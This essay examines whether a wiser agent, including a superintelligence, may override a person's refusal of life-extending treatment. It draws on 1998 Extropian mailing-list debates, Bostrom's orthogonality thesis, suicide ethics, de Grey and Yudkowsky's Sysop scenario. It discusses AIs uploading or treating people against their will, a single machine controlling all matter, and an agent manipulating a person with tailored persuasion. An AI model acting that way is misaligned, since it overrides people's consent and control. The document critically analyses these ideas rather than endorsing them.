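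This is a kind of wager, because if no choice is better than any other, nobody loses anything by acting as though some are. Alejandro Dubrovsky objected that there is a third possibility, in which the answers vary from one observer to another but a person can still get them wrong. Yudkowsky (1998) conceded the point and suggested replacing "observer-independent" with "opinion-independent". This matters for Agnes because, if the answers vary, the truth about how long she should live might depend on facts about her and need not apply to anyone else.

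Yudkowsky told Hughes that he would defer to a superintelligence even if he knew that this would kill people, himself included. He did not propose to exterminate anyone himself, and he thought that humans had a dismal record of deciding when ends justify means. He put the probability that the Singularity was a good thing at 98 per cent, but the probability that human awareness was a good thing at only 40 per cent.

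Hughes (1998) found it illogical to prefer an unknowable Singularity to his own awareness, which he was far more certain of. Yudkowsky had already answered that being sure something exists is different from being sure it is good. He said he was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, but that everyone would prefer superintelligence. That answer is correct, but it doesn't explain the 98 per cent. Someone who has no idea what is good is in a poor position to say that the Singularity is almost certainly good.

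Another member, Zenarchy, imagined a superintelligence that let everyone practise their own morality at home. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the Singularity was a gigantic tidal wave and "does not turn to our wishes". He also admitted that he had once predicted that the Powers would be ethical, and had been happy about it until he realised he had no idea what "ethical" meant.

The Power of 1997 might upload Agnes because it knew she was wrong to refuse, but the superintelligence of 1998 might act on a morality in which her good counts for nothing. If it killed her on those grounds, it would not be overriding her in the sense used so far, because it would not be acting for her sake.

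### Whether intelligence makes a mind good

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, first attacked the assumption that humans don't know what is right. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If humans already know some simple moral truths, they can use them before a superintelligence exists. For instance, if postponing the Singularity by a year dramatically improved everyone's chances of surviving it, they ought to wait. Yudkowsky replied that he did not *know* torture was wrong, though he thought it at least 90 per cent likely not to be right and would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He asked why Bostrom would not leave moral obligations to the superintelligences.

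Bostrom's other, more fundamental objection was that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why this should stop being possible above some level of intelligence. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but he treated whether it would act on that knowledge as a separate question. He therefore wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, preferably ones that placed great value on human survival.

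Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" because designers would make mistakes that a growing intelligence might amplify. He described a machine with a rigid definition of "human" and orders to keep humans alive. It would preserve a person for billions of years, forbid uploading and even relief from boredom, and leave the victim "endlessly screaming". He said he would prefer a quick death. He argued that it would be better to program the machine to look for correct answers than to give it any particular set of them.

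Bostrom (1998) thought that safeguards could make such an outcome very unlikely, for example a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. But a vote would not necessarily protect Agnes, since the majority might want everyone treated. Bostrom's remarks about people who refuse to upload are more useful to her. He wrote that such people might be a waste of resources, but that the universe has enough, so "Let's be generous." He also recommended sparing them as moral insurance, in case human life turned out to have great value. Both arguments give a machine reasons not to take Agnes's atoms or her share of the energy supply, but weaker reasons not to keep her alive for her own good.

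Dan Fabulich asked how a superintelligence would find the moral truth. Yudkowsky had observed that people judge any new value system by the one they already have, and said that he wanted to jump out of the system. Fabulich (1998) asked why a superintelligence would not be stuck in the same way: "Just because you're superintelligent doesn't mean you're transcendent." A mind that jumped too far out would also leave behind the rules of inference, and would have no logic to choose with.

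Two days later Fabulich added what he considered the larger problem, that there may be no moral truth to find. He argued that life would not then be meaningless, because people would still judge some outcomes better than others by their own standards. He described acting on those judgements as self-interest, in a broad sense that included Mother Teresa's work, and asked why a superintelligence would do anything else. Yudkowsky was proposing to build a machine to look for moral truth without knowing how the machine would recognise it. He had already admitted that he did not know how to gain access to moral truth, and that he thought it impossible for the human mind.

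### How often a wise agent may be wrong

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that an agent does want what is best for Agnes, and that the only doubt is whether it is right. Let p be the probability that it is mistaken. If it is right, treating her brings her a gain B. If it is mistaken, treating her does her a harm H. Overruling her is also a wrong in itself, with a cost W that she bears either way. On average, the override does more good than harm if

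(1 − p)B > pH + W

which is the same as p < (B − W)/(B + H). With invented values of 100 for both B and H and 20 for W, the agent breaks even at p = 80/200, or 0.4. The break-even point moves a good deal with the values:

| Gain if right (B) | Harm if wrong (H) | Wrong of overruling (W) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 300 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.89 |

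With the first row's values, a son who is wrong half the time does 20 more units of harm than good on average, while a machine that is wrong once in a hundred times does 78 more units of good than harm. This seems to support Yudkowsky's distinction between humans and Powers, but only as a difference of degree, because a human who was wrong only 30 per cent of the time would also be justified in overriding someone. Yudkowsky banned *all* humans from overriding one another, and the best defence of such a ban is that people are poor judges of their own p; Den Otter, for example, would have put his close to zero.

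The last row has the same problem as den Otter's gamble on a slight chance of revival. An agent that expected to give Agnes a thousand units of good life could treat her even if it was 89 per cent likely to be wrong.

Agnes, or whoever decides whether to let the agent act, also has to estimate p from outside. Suppose ten machines claim to be infallible. One of them is, and the other nine are wrong half the time. Someone who cannot tell them apart faces a 45 per cent chance of error from any machine they pick. That is above the break-even point of 0.4, so they should refuse all ten, including the infallible one.

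### An agent that is never wrong

For Yudkowsky's Power, p is zero, so the condition becomes B > W. Treating Agnes brings a gain of 100 and a loss of 20, which leaves her 80 units better off, but this does not establish that the Power may treat her.

If Agnes's refusal is a constraint on what others may do, W is not a downside to weigh against the benefit, and the size of the benefit is irrelevant. Suppose a friend knew with certainty that you would be happiest married to a particular colleague. Hardly anyone would conclude that your friend could force you to marry that colleague. Certainty would remove the risk of a bad match without giving your friend any authority over you. A defender of override can reply that most constraints may be broken to prevent a catastrophe, and that death is one. However, the usual examples involve saving people who want to be saved, and Agnes doesn't.

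Running her own life may also be part of what is good for Agnes, in which case B depends on who makes the decision. Suppose the extra centuries would be worth 100 to her if she chose them but only 15 if they were imposed, because most of their value would come from living a life of her own making. The Power would then leave her 5 units worse off, even though it made no mistake about her health or her future. An opponent might answer that 15 is far too low. After the treatment Agnes could still decide where to live, whom to love and what to do all day, so imposed years might be worth 70, and the override would leave her 50 units better off. The answer then depends on how much it matters for a person's life that she decides when it ends, and intelligence alone may not be enough to determine that.

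If there is an objective answer, a Power that was never wrong about morality would know it, including whether refusal is a constraint. If overruling Agnes was wrong, a Power that did what was right would leave her alone. So even if Powers would be right, it does not follow that they would override anyone. To conclude that they would, Yudkowsky would have needed to know the right answer, and he insisted that nobody did.

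### Yudkowsky's change of mind

By 2008 Yudkowsky had rejected the theory, and he published a series of posts about how he had come to believe it. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), reconstructs his 1997 argument. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero, so building a superintelligence is no worse than not building one. One can therefore ignore that possibility and act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to discover that meaning, so they need a superintelligence to discover it for them. Anyone who objects that the machine might wipe out humanity is claiming either that wiping out humanity would be right or that nothing is right.

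Looking back, he found more flaws than he could count. He had treated value as a sort of substance that outcomes contain, and "should" as pure compulsion, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had also assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel any mind was what humans mean by "right". Fabulich had already pointed to another flaw. Things would still matter to people if there were no objective morality, so that possibility can't be left out of the reasoning. Human extinction could then still be a disaster by the standards of everyone who died.

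Yudkowsky warned that he did not trust his memory of the argument and could not bear to reread his old writings. His posts from 1998 were less confident than he remembered. He had written that if the new minds were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", and that he saw no way to find out except by trying. He had noticed the flaw in the argument but was willing to go ahead anyway. He later condemned this approach, saying that nobody should build a superintelligence based on a best guess about something they do not understand.

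Yudkowsky (2008), in *Could Anything Be Right?*, explains why the machine would probably not have found the answer. When he was younger, he had assumed that a generic superintelligence with no built-in values, which he now called a "ghost of perfect emptiness", was bound to reason its way to morality. But reasoning means running some particular computation. A programmer who knows nothing about morality has no reason to expect one program to discover it sooner than another, and the machine has the same problem when it designs its successor. Fabulich had asked a similar question ten years earlier.

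He also came to hold something like Bostrom's view that people already know some moral truths. He argued that if he had known nothing about right and wrong, the words would have meant nothing to him. He asked how a morality that no human could perceive, or find any argument for adopting, would differ from a stone tablet inscribed with "Thou shalt murder" and no justification. He now started from the ways humans already respond to moral arguments, including the intuition that joy is better than sorrow, and left all of it open to later criticism.

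A reader commented that intuitions are just as arbitrary as the tablet, since people happen to find their intuitions in DNA and the tablet's command in stone. However, people can use some of their intuitions to criticise others, whereas a bare command gives them nothing to reason with. That does not prove that human intuitions are true, but it does limit what a wiser agent can claim about Agnes. On Yudkowsky's later view, a consideration that could never move any human being does not make her choice a mistake, although one that she has merely failed to see might.

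### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's objection of 1998 became the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind with any amount of that skill could use it to count the grains of sand on an island. He allows for some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

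The thesis is compatible with objective morality. Bostrom considers the possibility that moral facts exist and that anyone who fully understood them would be motivated to obey them. Even then, a machine could plan very well while lacking whatever faculty it would need to understand them. Yudkowsky came to hold the thesis too. Replying to him, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted his summary that "AIs are not automatically nice" and that moral internalism, the view that recognising a moral truth is enough to motivate a person to act on it, is false. Caplan agreed with the first statement and found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

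The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not show that any particular superintelligence would be bad, or that nobody could build a good one. But it does mean that the intelligence of the agent at Agnes's bedside is not proof that the agent wants what is best for her. If it does want that, the most likely explanation is that somebody succeeded in giving it the right goals. By 2004 Yudkowsky was proposing to base those goals on extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Whatever the goals are, humans have to choose them, and Yudkowsky's warning to den Otter applies to those humans too, because they are not Powers either.

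## Adults who choose to die or decline treatment for ageing

Den Otter's relatives refused a rescue that would have come after death, and they were going to die anyway. On 24 February 1998 Darren Reynolds asked the same mailing list what members would do if someone they knew decided, rationally and carefully, that it was time to end their life. Would they respect that person's liberty or take it away by force? He had noticed that the list's introductory message advertised "ethics for survival and flourishing", while most members seemed to think people could do as they liked if they harmed nobody else.

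The person Reynolds described is rare. Suicidal crises often pass within hours or days, doctors can treat the depression behind many of them, and most people who survive one do not later die by suicide. Someone in a crisis needs company and urgent help from a crisis line, a doctor or the emergency services, and no principle of self-direction is a reason to withhold it. Reynolds assumed in his email that his friend's decision was of another kind, which is hard to establish in practice.

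### Answers from the list

Sandberg thought that everybody should control their own life, and that people who cannot decide whether to live or die are "fundamentally limited". If someone had rational reasons for choosing to die, he would offer advice for or against it but otherwise not interfere. He usually judged ethical questions by the total diversity of the universe. A death might reduce that diversity, but he argued that giving others control over people's lives might reduce it even more in the long run. He admitted that this was "by no means obvious" and expected others to weigh it differently.

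The argument from diversity is a good reason not to set up an authority over life and death, but it hardly applies to a friend who stops one suicide and claims no wider power. Only Sandberg's first claim, that the decision belongs to the person, protects them in every case, and he gives little argument for it.

Greg Burch (1998), a lawyer and a director of the Extropy Institute, took the opposite side. He thought that anyone who wanted to die but was not in intolerable pain from an organic cause was so irrational that they lost at least some of their right to autonomy. Their friends then had a duty to stop them and help them, whatever they said. Burch called this "not an entirely satisfactory solution" to a moral paradox, and described it as "the practical politics of friendship".

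Most people would probably do as Burch says, and since crises often pass, they would usually be right. But his rule treats the decision itself as proof of irrationality. It also discounts mental suffering, however severe, because it counts only pain with an organic cause.

Den Otter did count mental suffering. He again predicted that the person would be grateful for being saved, this time because future doctors would have the revived person "hedonistically engineered so that satisfaction is guaranteed". Such a person would be grateful whether or not the rescue had been good for him, so his gratitude would not be evidence that it was. Michael Lorrey (1998) replied that the last thing he wanted was a do-gooder to save him from himself, and he objected to saving people by force and then brainwashing them into being thankful. He added that a drunk can't get sober without the will to do so. That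 may be true of addiction, but someone in a temporary crisis mainly needs time, which other people can provide.

Reynolds thought den Otter had oversimplified the matter. When a real person is rational but suicidal, he wrote, "you either have to let them go, or lock them up". Geoff Smith (1998) suggested a middle course, in which each person would tell at least one other person what to treat as a sign of mental illness in them and how to respond, including by temporarily limiting their freedom. Smith thought he might sign such a contract himself, and he preferred it to letting the state define mental illness for him. He worried, however, that it could be misinterpreted. For example, a clause ordering a straitjacket if he moved to Siberia would need revising if global warming made Siberia a tropical paradise.

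Smith's contract gives the friend an authority that neither Burch nor den Otter could claim, because the person restrained has granted it. Some health services now use advance statements of this kind for patients whose illness comes and goes. However, such agreements only cover people who sign them. Agnes, who turned down the treatment for ageing, has signed nothing, and if she did sign something, she would probably instruct the agent not to intervene.

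The members also disagreed about who would decide what counts as illness. Lorrey claimed that psychologists call people mentally ill merely for seeing reality differently from the mainstream, which would make everyone on the list "quite insane". Sandberg answered that psychology has no accepted definition of normality. Lorrey then wrote that an outsider might say Extropians confuse fantasy with reality and show little concern for their own safety, since they want to have themselves frozen and their minds uploaded. Sandberg replied that a serious psychiatrist would find at most a fairly benign personality disorder. He was probably right about psychiatrists, but under Burch's rule the judges are a person's friends, and Sandberg said one of his own friends considered him mad for discussing uploading.

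### Whether a right to live includes a right not to

In January 2000 Randy Smith (2000) agreed with another member that self-ownership gives a sane person the right to choose the time of her own death, and he wanted the Extropian platform to include assisted suicide. Robert Owen (2000) asked whether belonging to the group committed him to whatever some members supported.

That December, Lorrey repeated an argument he had used against den Otter. He argued that a right to live implies a right not to live, just as a right to speak implies a right to stay silent, and that restricting this right enslaves the individual to the state. He was answering a member who had called suicide cowardly. Molloy (2000), in *Suicide*, withdrew the word, though he still thought it fitted people who were avoiding more responsible courses of action. He gave the example of somebody sparing their family a burden as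 an admirable case. This is a bad example, because people in a suicidal crisis very often believe they are a burden, and their families very often disagree.

Lorrey's inference holds for only some rights. Children have a right to education, yet the law makes them attend school. Mill held that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, since the sale would end the very freedom that justified allowing it. Philosophers of law explain the difference with two theories. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over what others may do, so the holder can waive it. On the interest theory, a right protects something that is good for the holder, who may have no power to give it up. Lorrey assumes the will theory. Someone who held the interest theory could accept a right to life and still stop Reynolds's friend, if living was in the friend's interest.

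Agnes needs much less than Lorrey claimed. She wants to refuse a treatment, and the law has long protected such refusals. She does not ask anyone to help her die, and she does nothing to bring about her death.

### How medicine judges competence

In *Suicide woman allowed to die*, the bioethicist Savulescu reprints a 1995 paper that traces this protection to a 1914 American judgment, in which Justice Benjamin Cardozo held that an adult of sound mind may decide what happens to their own body. Doctors now ask whether a patient is competent. Savulescu takes three conditions for competence from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock: the patient must be able to communicate and understand, be able to reason and deliberate, and have reasonably stable values. Under English law, which applies a similar test to each decision separately, an unwise decision does not by itself show that a person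 lacks capacity.

Doctors usually treat people after a suicide attempt without waiting for consent. Savulescu gives four reasons for doing so: the patient is probably depressed or otherwise ill, may have been asking for help, may have acted on impulse and later be glad to have survived, and will have no second chance if doctors wrongly withhold treatment. He thinks these reasons justify treatment by default when nobody knows whether the patient is competent, but he argues that a refusal should stand if a proper assessment finds the patient competent. He accepts that there may be few such patients.

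An assessment can miss depression, because a depressed person may understand every fact and reason correctly from them while being unable to imagine ever feeling better. The condition about stable values is meant to catch this, but it takes time to check. Checking is easier with Agnes, because she will still be alive next month and can be asked again.

Savulescu also asks whether a competent choice has to be rational. On one account, the person only has to be well informed, avoid errors of logic and vividly imagine the consequences. On another, other people must find the person's reasons acceptable. He observes that people let a Jehovah's Witness refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for fear of hell, and asks why a considered judgement that one's future life is not worth living should count for less. Both are judgements about what matters in a person's own life, and he concludes that neither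 is in itself evidence of mental illness.

Some transhumanist writing may leave less room for this choice. Bugajska (2021), in *Is Transhumanism the Solution to Euthanasia?*, quotes Bostrom's proviso that a decision to die should be "well-considered and informed", and his remark that the right to make it may matter more once medicine has slowed or stopped ageing. But she reads a later essay of his as treating the wish to die as a sign of mental imbalance that calls for a cure. She combines the two statements into a trap modelled on Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*: everybody has a right to a voluntary death, but nobody who wants to die is sane, so nobody can use the right.

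The trap depends on the second step. Bostrom's proviso counts against that step, because requiring a decision to be well considered would be pointless if no such decision could be. The three conditions for competence also avoid the trap, because they test how a person decides without restricting what she decides. Burch and den Otter held something like the second step, so the trap applies to them.

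### The "pro-aging trance"

Far more people will decline a treatment for ageing than will choose to end their lives. The best-known explanation for their refusal, from the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, is a kind of delusion he calls the "pro-aging trance". He argues that people find the prospect of slow and certain decline so distressing that they put it out of their minds and persuade themselves that ageing is acceptable. They defend this belief, he says, with mistakes they would never make about anything else, much as a hypnotised person will invent a bad explanation rather than give up a suggestion. In the abstract of a journal essay, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey in JET*, he argues that nothing morally distinguishes ageing from other causes of disability and death, and that "psychological forces posing as philosophical arguments" maintain the distinction.

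De Grey's clearest example comes from *Old People Are People Too* (2007), his essay in the online debate magazine Cato Unbound. In Greek myth, the goddess Eos asked Zeus to make her lover Tithonus immortal but forgot to ask for eternal youth, so he grew decrepit. The "Tithonus error" is de Grey's name for the idea that medicine could postpone death without postponing ageing. He thinks this is biologically absurd because frail people are always at high risk of dying.

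A refusal that rests on the Tithonus error is uninformed, so soft paternalism would allow someone to interfere with it, at least for long enough to explain the mistake. But even if he is right about most people, Agnes did not make that mistake. She knew the offer was for the health she had at thirty.

De Grey's theory would cover her only if the trance could work without any particular false belief. Refusal would then be the only symptom, so nobody could refuse competently. Somebody could equally say that the fear of death has put life-extensionists in a trance, and use that to explain away any argument they offered.

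The theory usefully predicts that if people accept ageing because nothing can be done about it, their acceptance should weaken once something can be done. Agnes's acceptance did not weaken when that happened.

In a passage reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey at Cato Unbound*, de Grey argues that the delay between an act and a death makes no moral difference, since courts punish a murderer equally for using a gun or a booby trap. He adds that action and inaction are "morally indistinguishable", so failing to work on ageing today leads to deaths. He concludes that there is a duty to develop the treatment, but his argument leaves open whether anybody must take it.

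Even on his premise that inaction is the same as action, a doctor who leaves Agnes untreated on her instructions has done the equivalent of ending a person's life at that person's own considered request. People disagree about whether that is permissible, but few call it murder.

Another of de Grey's arguments favours Agnes. According to the summary in Cato Unbound's *Making Death Optional* (2007), he regards being reconciled to death as a kind of discrimination, because "old people are people too". If so, an old person's refusal should count for as much as a young person's. Doctors do not force chemotherapy on a competent woman of forty, even when it would probably save her, so an agent would also be discriminating if it forced treatment on Agnes because she was eighty and resigned to death.

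In Cato Unbound's *Ageless Mortals* (2007), the political scientist Diana Schaub wrote that if the desire for self-preservation and the fear of death did not recruit enough people to the cause of life extension, calls to duty wouldn't either. Before agreeing to a great deal more life, she wanted to think about how more life relates to a good life, and this reason for hesitating doesn't rest on a mistake about biology.

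### Acceptable deathism and amortality

De Grey's allies have been more explicit about compulsion. In *Acceptable Deathism and Individual Choice*, an August 2007 post on Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for longer healthy lives, the blogger has "no problem with people who sincerely wish to age and/or die". He includes even people who harm their future selves by never thinking about their future health. He accepts education and persuasion but leaves the choice to the individual. He reserves his contempt for those who would force an early death on others, for instance by having governments block research, and he calls that murder. His example of an acceptable deathist is a Christian writer who rejects the transhumanist goal because he already expects eternal life. The blogger considers that belief fatal but still wants a world in which people may hold it. He also would not force anyone to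 join the fight against ageing.

This is more permissive than soft paternalism, since it protects even badly informed choices. It also has a difficulty, because if people who neglect their health hurt "the person they will one day be", an opponent could treat that future person as somebody else and protect her like any other victim. But Agnes at ninety will have the same memories and children, and very likely the same opinions, so she may be glad that nobody interfered.

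Another Fight Aging! post, *Follow the Example of Aubrey de Grey*, uses harsher language. It grants that stoicism was rational when nobody could do anything about ageing, but with the first therapies in clinical development, it calls coming to terms with ageing "self-sabotage" and "a slow form of suicide". This rhetoric may help get research funded. Taken literally, it would put Agnes in the same class as Reynolds's friend, and anyone who shared Burch's view of suicide would then have a duty to stop her. But her case differs in ways that matter to any rescuer, since she is in no crisis and nobody has to act at a particular moment to save her.

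*Short Essays on Life and Death* turns the permissive view into a principle for governments. It coins the word "amortality", by analogy with "amoral", for neutrality about how long people live. It argues that society should protect people equally from dying against their will and from living against their will. The essays aim to let people choose, and they reject a society of "obligate immortals" who are unable to die. They compare this freedom to choose with freedom of expression, which people can defend together while disagreeing about what anyone should say.

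The principle is neutral about how long people live but not about ageing, which the essays call a disease and an injustice. This is consistent, since ageing kills people who want to live. But neutrality is hard to maintain in specific cases. The essays imagine inoculating children against senility, so that everybody stays healthy indefinitely unless they decide to die. A child can't consent to that, and if she later wanted a natural old age, she couldn't have one. Withholding the inoculation would be no more neutral, because other children would then age when they didn't want to. A treatment that adults take regularly and can stop, like the one offered to Agnes, comes closer to the principle.

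The essays also cite with approval the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who opposed all forcible prevention of suicide. This takes the principle too far, because someone who wants to die tonight may be glad to be alive next week, and a government that protects only the wish to die is not neutral between the two. The essays partly acknowledge this by raising the question of whether elderly people who choose death would still do so if society were better equipped to help them flourish.

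### What people tell pollsters

It is unclear how many refusals of life extension rest on mistakes. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six per cent said no and 38 per cent said yes, although 68 per cent thought that most other people would want them. The question included no promise of good health, so respondents had to imagine for themselves what being 120 would be like.

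Donner and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked about a thousand American adults how long they wanted to live, and varied whether the question guaranteed lasting mental and physical health. Well over two-thirds wanted to reach at least 120 when health was guaranteed, and clearly fewer did when it was not. This is what one would expect if many people make something like the Tithonus error. It also counts against the idea that people are in a trance that facts cannot reach, because adding one sentence to the question changed many answers.

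A minority still preferred a shorter life in guaranteed health. Barnett and Helphrey (2021), in *Who wants to live forever?*, asked 911 adults of different ages about a hypothetical treatment that would let them live for ever. A third would take it, 42 per cent would not, and a quarter were unsure. Living for ever is a more frightening offer than living to 120, so the figures are not directly comparable. None of these people was offered a real treatment, and they might choose quite differently if they were.

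### Information or force

If someone refuses treatment because they misunderstand what old age is like, the obvious remedy is to inform them, and force adds nothing. Mill allowed a passer-by to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge only because there was no time to warn him, but there is plenty of time to warn someone about ageing. If the treatment restores health as well as preserving it, a person who declines at sixty can change her mind at seventy.

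Waiting does put Agnes at risk. If her risk of dying stays at an illustrative 5 per cent a year, she has about a 10 per cent chance of dying within two years and a 40 per cent chance within ten. An agent that thinks she is mistaken therefore has a reason to talk to her soon. It has no comparable reason to treat her first, because finding out whether she understands the offer takes an afternoon.

If Agnes knows all the facts and still disagrees about what makes a life good, more information will not resolve the disagreement. Only force could then change the outcome, and it would not correct her mistake, if she has made one.

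### Levin's charge

Transhumanists' own arguments may commit them to using force at that point. In *Playing to lose*, published by Oxford University Press, the philosopher Susan Levin accuses them of holding two incompatible positions. When critics compare them to the eugenicists, who used state power to try to improve the population, transhumanists answer that everyone will choose for themselves and that a choice is legitimate because it expresses the chooser's values. But when they explain why people ought to want enhancement, they add up benefits and harms as utilitarians do. Utilitarianism values only well-being for its own sake, so autonomy matters only as far as it promotes well-being. Levin argues that utilitarians move easily from saying that something is morally required to saying that the law should require it.

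Levin gives several examples. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that humanity needs biomedical enhancement of altruism and the sense of justice to avoid extinction, and such a programme would have to include everybody. Advocates of cognitive enhancement compare it to fluoridated water, vaccines and seatbelt laws, some of which are compulsory. The philosopher John Harris judges whether a condition is harmful by comparing it with the possible alternatives, so on his view failing to use an available enhancement does harm. As Levin reads him, Bostrom favours pressure through insurance, health care and education to prepare society for legal mandates. If her reading is right, this is hard to reconcile with his statement that death should be voluntary, and it supports her charge of inconsistency.

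None of these examples concerns ageing, but Levin (2024), in *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism Is Dangerously Un-radical*, infers from de Grey's work that refusing an available treatment for ageing could count as irrational. She adds that using it might become morally required because it would reduce health-care costs and raise productivity.

If a government treated Agnes to save money, it would be acting for the taxpayers' good, so it would not be overriding her in the sense used so far. It would need a different justification, and the comparison with vaccines provides a weak one, because an unvaccinated child can infect other children and ageing is not contagious. The government could ask Agnes to insure herself against whatever she costs the health service, which would impose on her much less than altering her body for centuries. Levin herself notes that most American states allow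 religious exemptions from school vaccination, so even compulsory vaccination leaves some room for conscience.

Harris's definition of harm does not justify force either, at least on Mill's terms, because Mill allowed compulsion only to prevent harm to others. Agnes may be worse off than she could have been, which is all the deprivation argument claims, but she has done that to herself.

Savulescu can reply more directly by distinguishing what morality requires from what the law should enforce. He and Guy Kahane defend the Principle of Procreative Beneficence, which holds that parents ought to aim for the child who can expect the most well-being. Levin reports that they consider this a moral requirement but think the law should not enforce it. She answers that their utilitarian framework undermines this distinction. But utilitarians judge a law by its consequences, which can include frightened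 patients, abusive officials and mistakes that affect millions of people, so a law can be bad even if everyone ought to do what it commands. Mill, for example, was a utilitarian who wrote a famous defence of individual liberty. Levin could still reply that utilitarianism protects individual choice only as long as compulsion does more harm than good. If a superhuman agent made no mistakes and frightened nobody, most utilitarian objections to compulsion would no longer apply.

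The word "irrational" causes Savulescu more trouble. Levin quotes him as calling it irrational to settle for less than the greatest available enhancement. In his paper on suicide, Savulescu had written that a highly irrational refusal of life-saving treatment is a reason to doubt the patient's competence. Together, these statements would allow a doctor to question Agnes's competence because she turned down extra centuries. Savulescu can avoid this by distinguishing two senses of rationality. Agnes has the facts and makes no error of logic, so her refusal is rational in the sense that bears on competence, even if it doesn't maximise anything. This answer works only if everyone who uses the word remembers which sense they mean.

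The charge also applies to some transhumanists much more than to others. Levin uses the term for anyone who urges radical enhancement and sees nothing wrong with ceasing to be human, whatever they call themselves, and she names Harris, Bostrom, Savulescu, de Grey and Mark Walker. Sandberg's right to one's own body does not depend on total well-being, and More forbids coercion outright. Someone can also respect a person's choice while telling her that she is choosing badly, as doctors do every day.

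Levin's second argument would defeat the case for override at a much earlier step. Borrowing from Immanuel Kant, she holds that an ageless existence lies beyond what humans can experience or understand, so nobody can say with confidence that it would be better or worse than ours. If so, nobody can say that Agnes is mistaken. This may well be true of eternity, but it's less convincing about the next ten years in good health, since many people have already experienced ten healthy years at a younger age. With her treatment, Agnes would never have to accept more than that at a time.

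### Nudging people towards treatment

In *Ethical Transhumanism*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, Robinson (2021) proposes using nudges to promote enhancement without mandates. A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to take one option but leaves the others open. Under opt-out organ donation, for example, people are donors unless they say otherwise. Governments have used nudges to encourage organ donation, infant vaccination and sober driving. Robinson argues that they could do the same for longer and healthier lives, and that starting early would reduce the common preference for the status quo. She wants people to be more engaged and reflective when they make decisions about enhancement, which she thinks would also protect them from the boredom and alienation that critics predict.

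A clinic might send everybody an appointment for anti-ageing treatment when they turn sixty, which they could cancel with one call. This would help people who want the treatment but never get round to arranging it. If the clinic also explained what the treatment does, it could correct the Tithonus error, the mistaken belief that a longer life must mean more years of frailty. Agnes would cancel her appointment, and nobody would have overruled her choice.

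Robinson also defends less open nudges that act on the emotions, arguing that emotions contribute to reasoned behaviour. A film of an old woman missing her great-granddaughter's wedding might remind Agnes of something she had forgotten to consider, or it might frighten her into a decision she would reject when calm. If fear drove her decision, her consent would be worth little, even though she gave it freely in the legal sense.

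How well a nudge respects Agnes also depends on who designs it. A health department knows that a certain letter raises uptake by a few per cent, but it cannot predict which recipients will respond, and anybody can ignore the letter. An agent that understood Agnes completely could work out which words, on which evening, would make her agree. Although she would sign the form herself, the agent would have decided the outcome just as much as if it had treated her in her sleep.

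## Uploading people without their consent

In 1997 Yudkowsky suggested that infallible Powers might upload people against their will. By 2001 he was designing such a mind, but one that could do nothing to people without their consent. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a machine that would benefit humans and not harm them, even after it became too powerful for anyone to control. It was published by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where he was a research fellow.

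### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky expected the first machine capable of improving itself to become superintelligent within weeks or even hours. It would soon master nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, which would give it almost absolute physical power over the world. A Friendly machine would have to decide how much of this power to use. He thought it would probably become a Sysop, short for "system operator", which in the 1990s meant someone who ran an electronic bulletin board.

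The Sysop would be the operating system for all the matter in human space. Just as an ordinary operating system stops one program from writing over another's memory, the Sysop would stop anyone from killing, injuring or altering a person without that person's explicit permission. It would do this by controlling the matter involved, and Yudkowsky compared a violation to breaking the conservation of momentum. Otherwise people could do as they liked. A man who disliked interference might never notice the Sysop unless he tried to turn his own property into a laser and aim it at your house, in which case he would get an "illegal operation" error.

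Yudkowsky had two reasons for expecting one Sysop instead of many separate powers, both starting from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are uploads living in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that hold enormous numbers of minds. The polises are at peace, but Yudkowsky doubted that this would last. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressive superintelligence could destroy everyone not protected by another superintelligence. If defence is easier, the rulers of a "hell polis" could create and torture countless victims, and nobody outside could rescue them.

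He compared the first danger to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. Suppose, for illustration, that each new superintelligence has a 2 per cent chance of being an aggressor. After fifty of them, the chance that at least one was an aggressor is about 64 per cent. If the first becomes a Sysop and prevents rivals from arising, the chance stays at 2 per cent. This assumes that the first machine is at least as trustworthy as the later ones would have been. If it isn't, nobody will be left to oppose it.

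### Why consent is the test

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Cryo-suspension for death row*, had told the Extropians' list that "pain and coercion and death are bad things, period". This was a change from 1997, when he had thought death too common and too simple to count as evil. But the new statement doesn't rank coercion and death, and forcing Agnes to go on living would use coercion to prevent death. A bracketed remark later in the same message suggests that avoiding coercion mattered more to him: "Murdering someone post-Sysop is impossible without explicit consent, of course." A machine whose main purpose was to prevent death would make no exception for consent.

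In the book he considered a stronger view, that individual volition (what a person chooses) might be the only part of Friendliness that matters. On this view, death is wrong only when the person does not want to die. He knew of no good argument for death outside fairy tales, so he presumably thought Agnes was making a mistake. But he wanted to let each person decide what is good, because this made many moral problems much simpler, including whether life is better than death.

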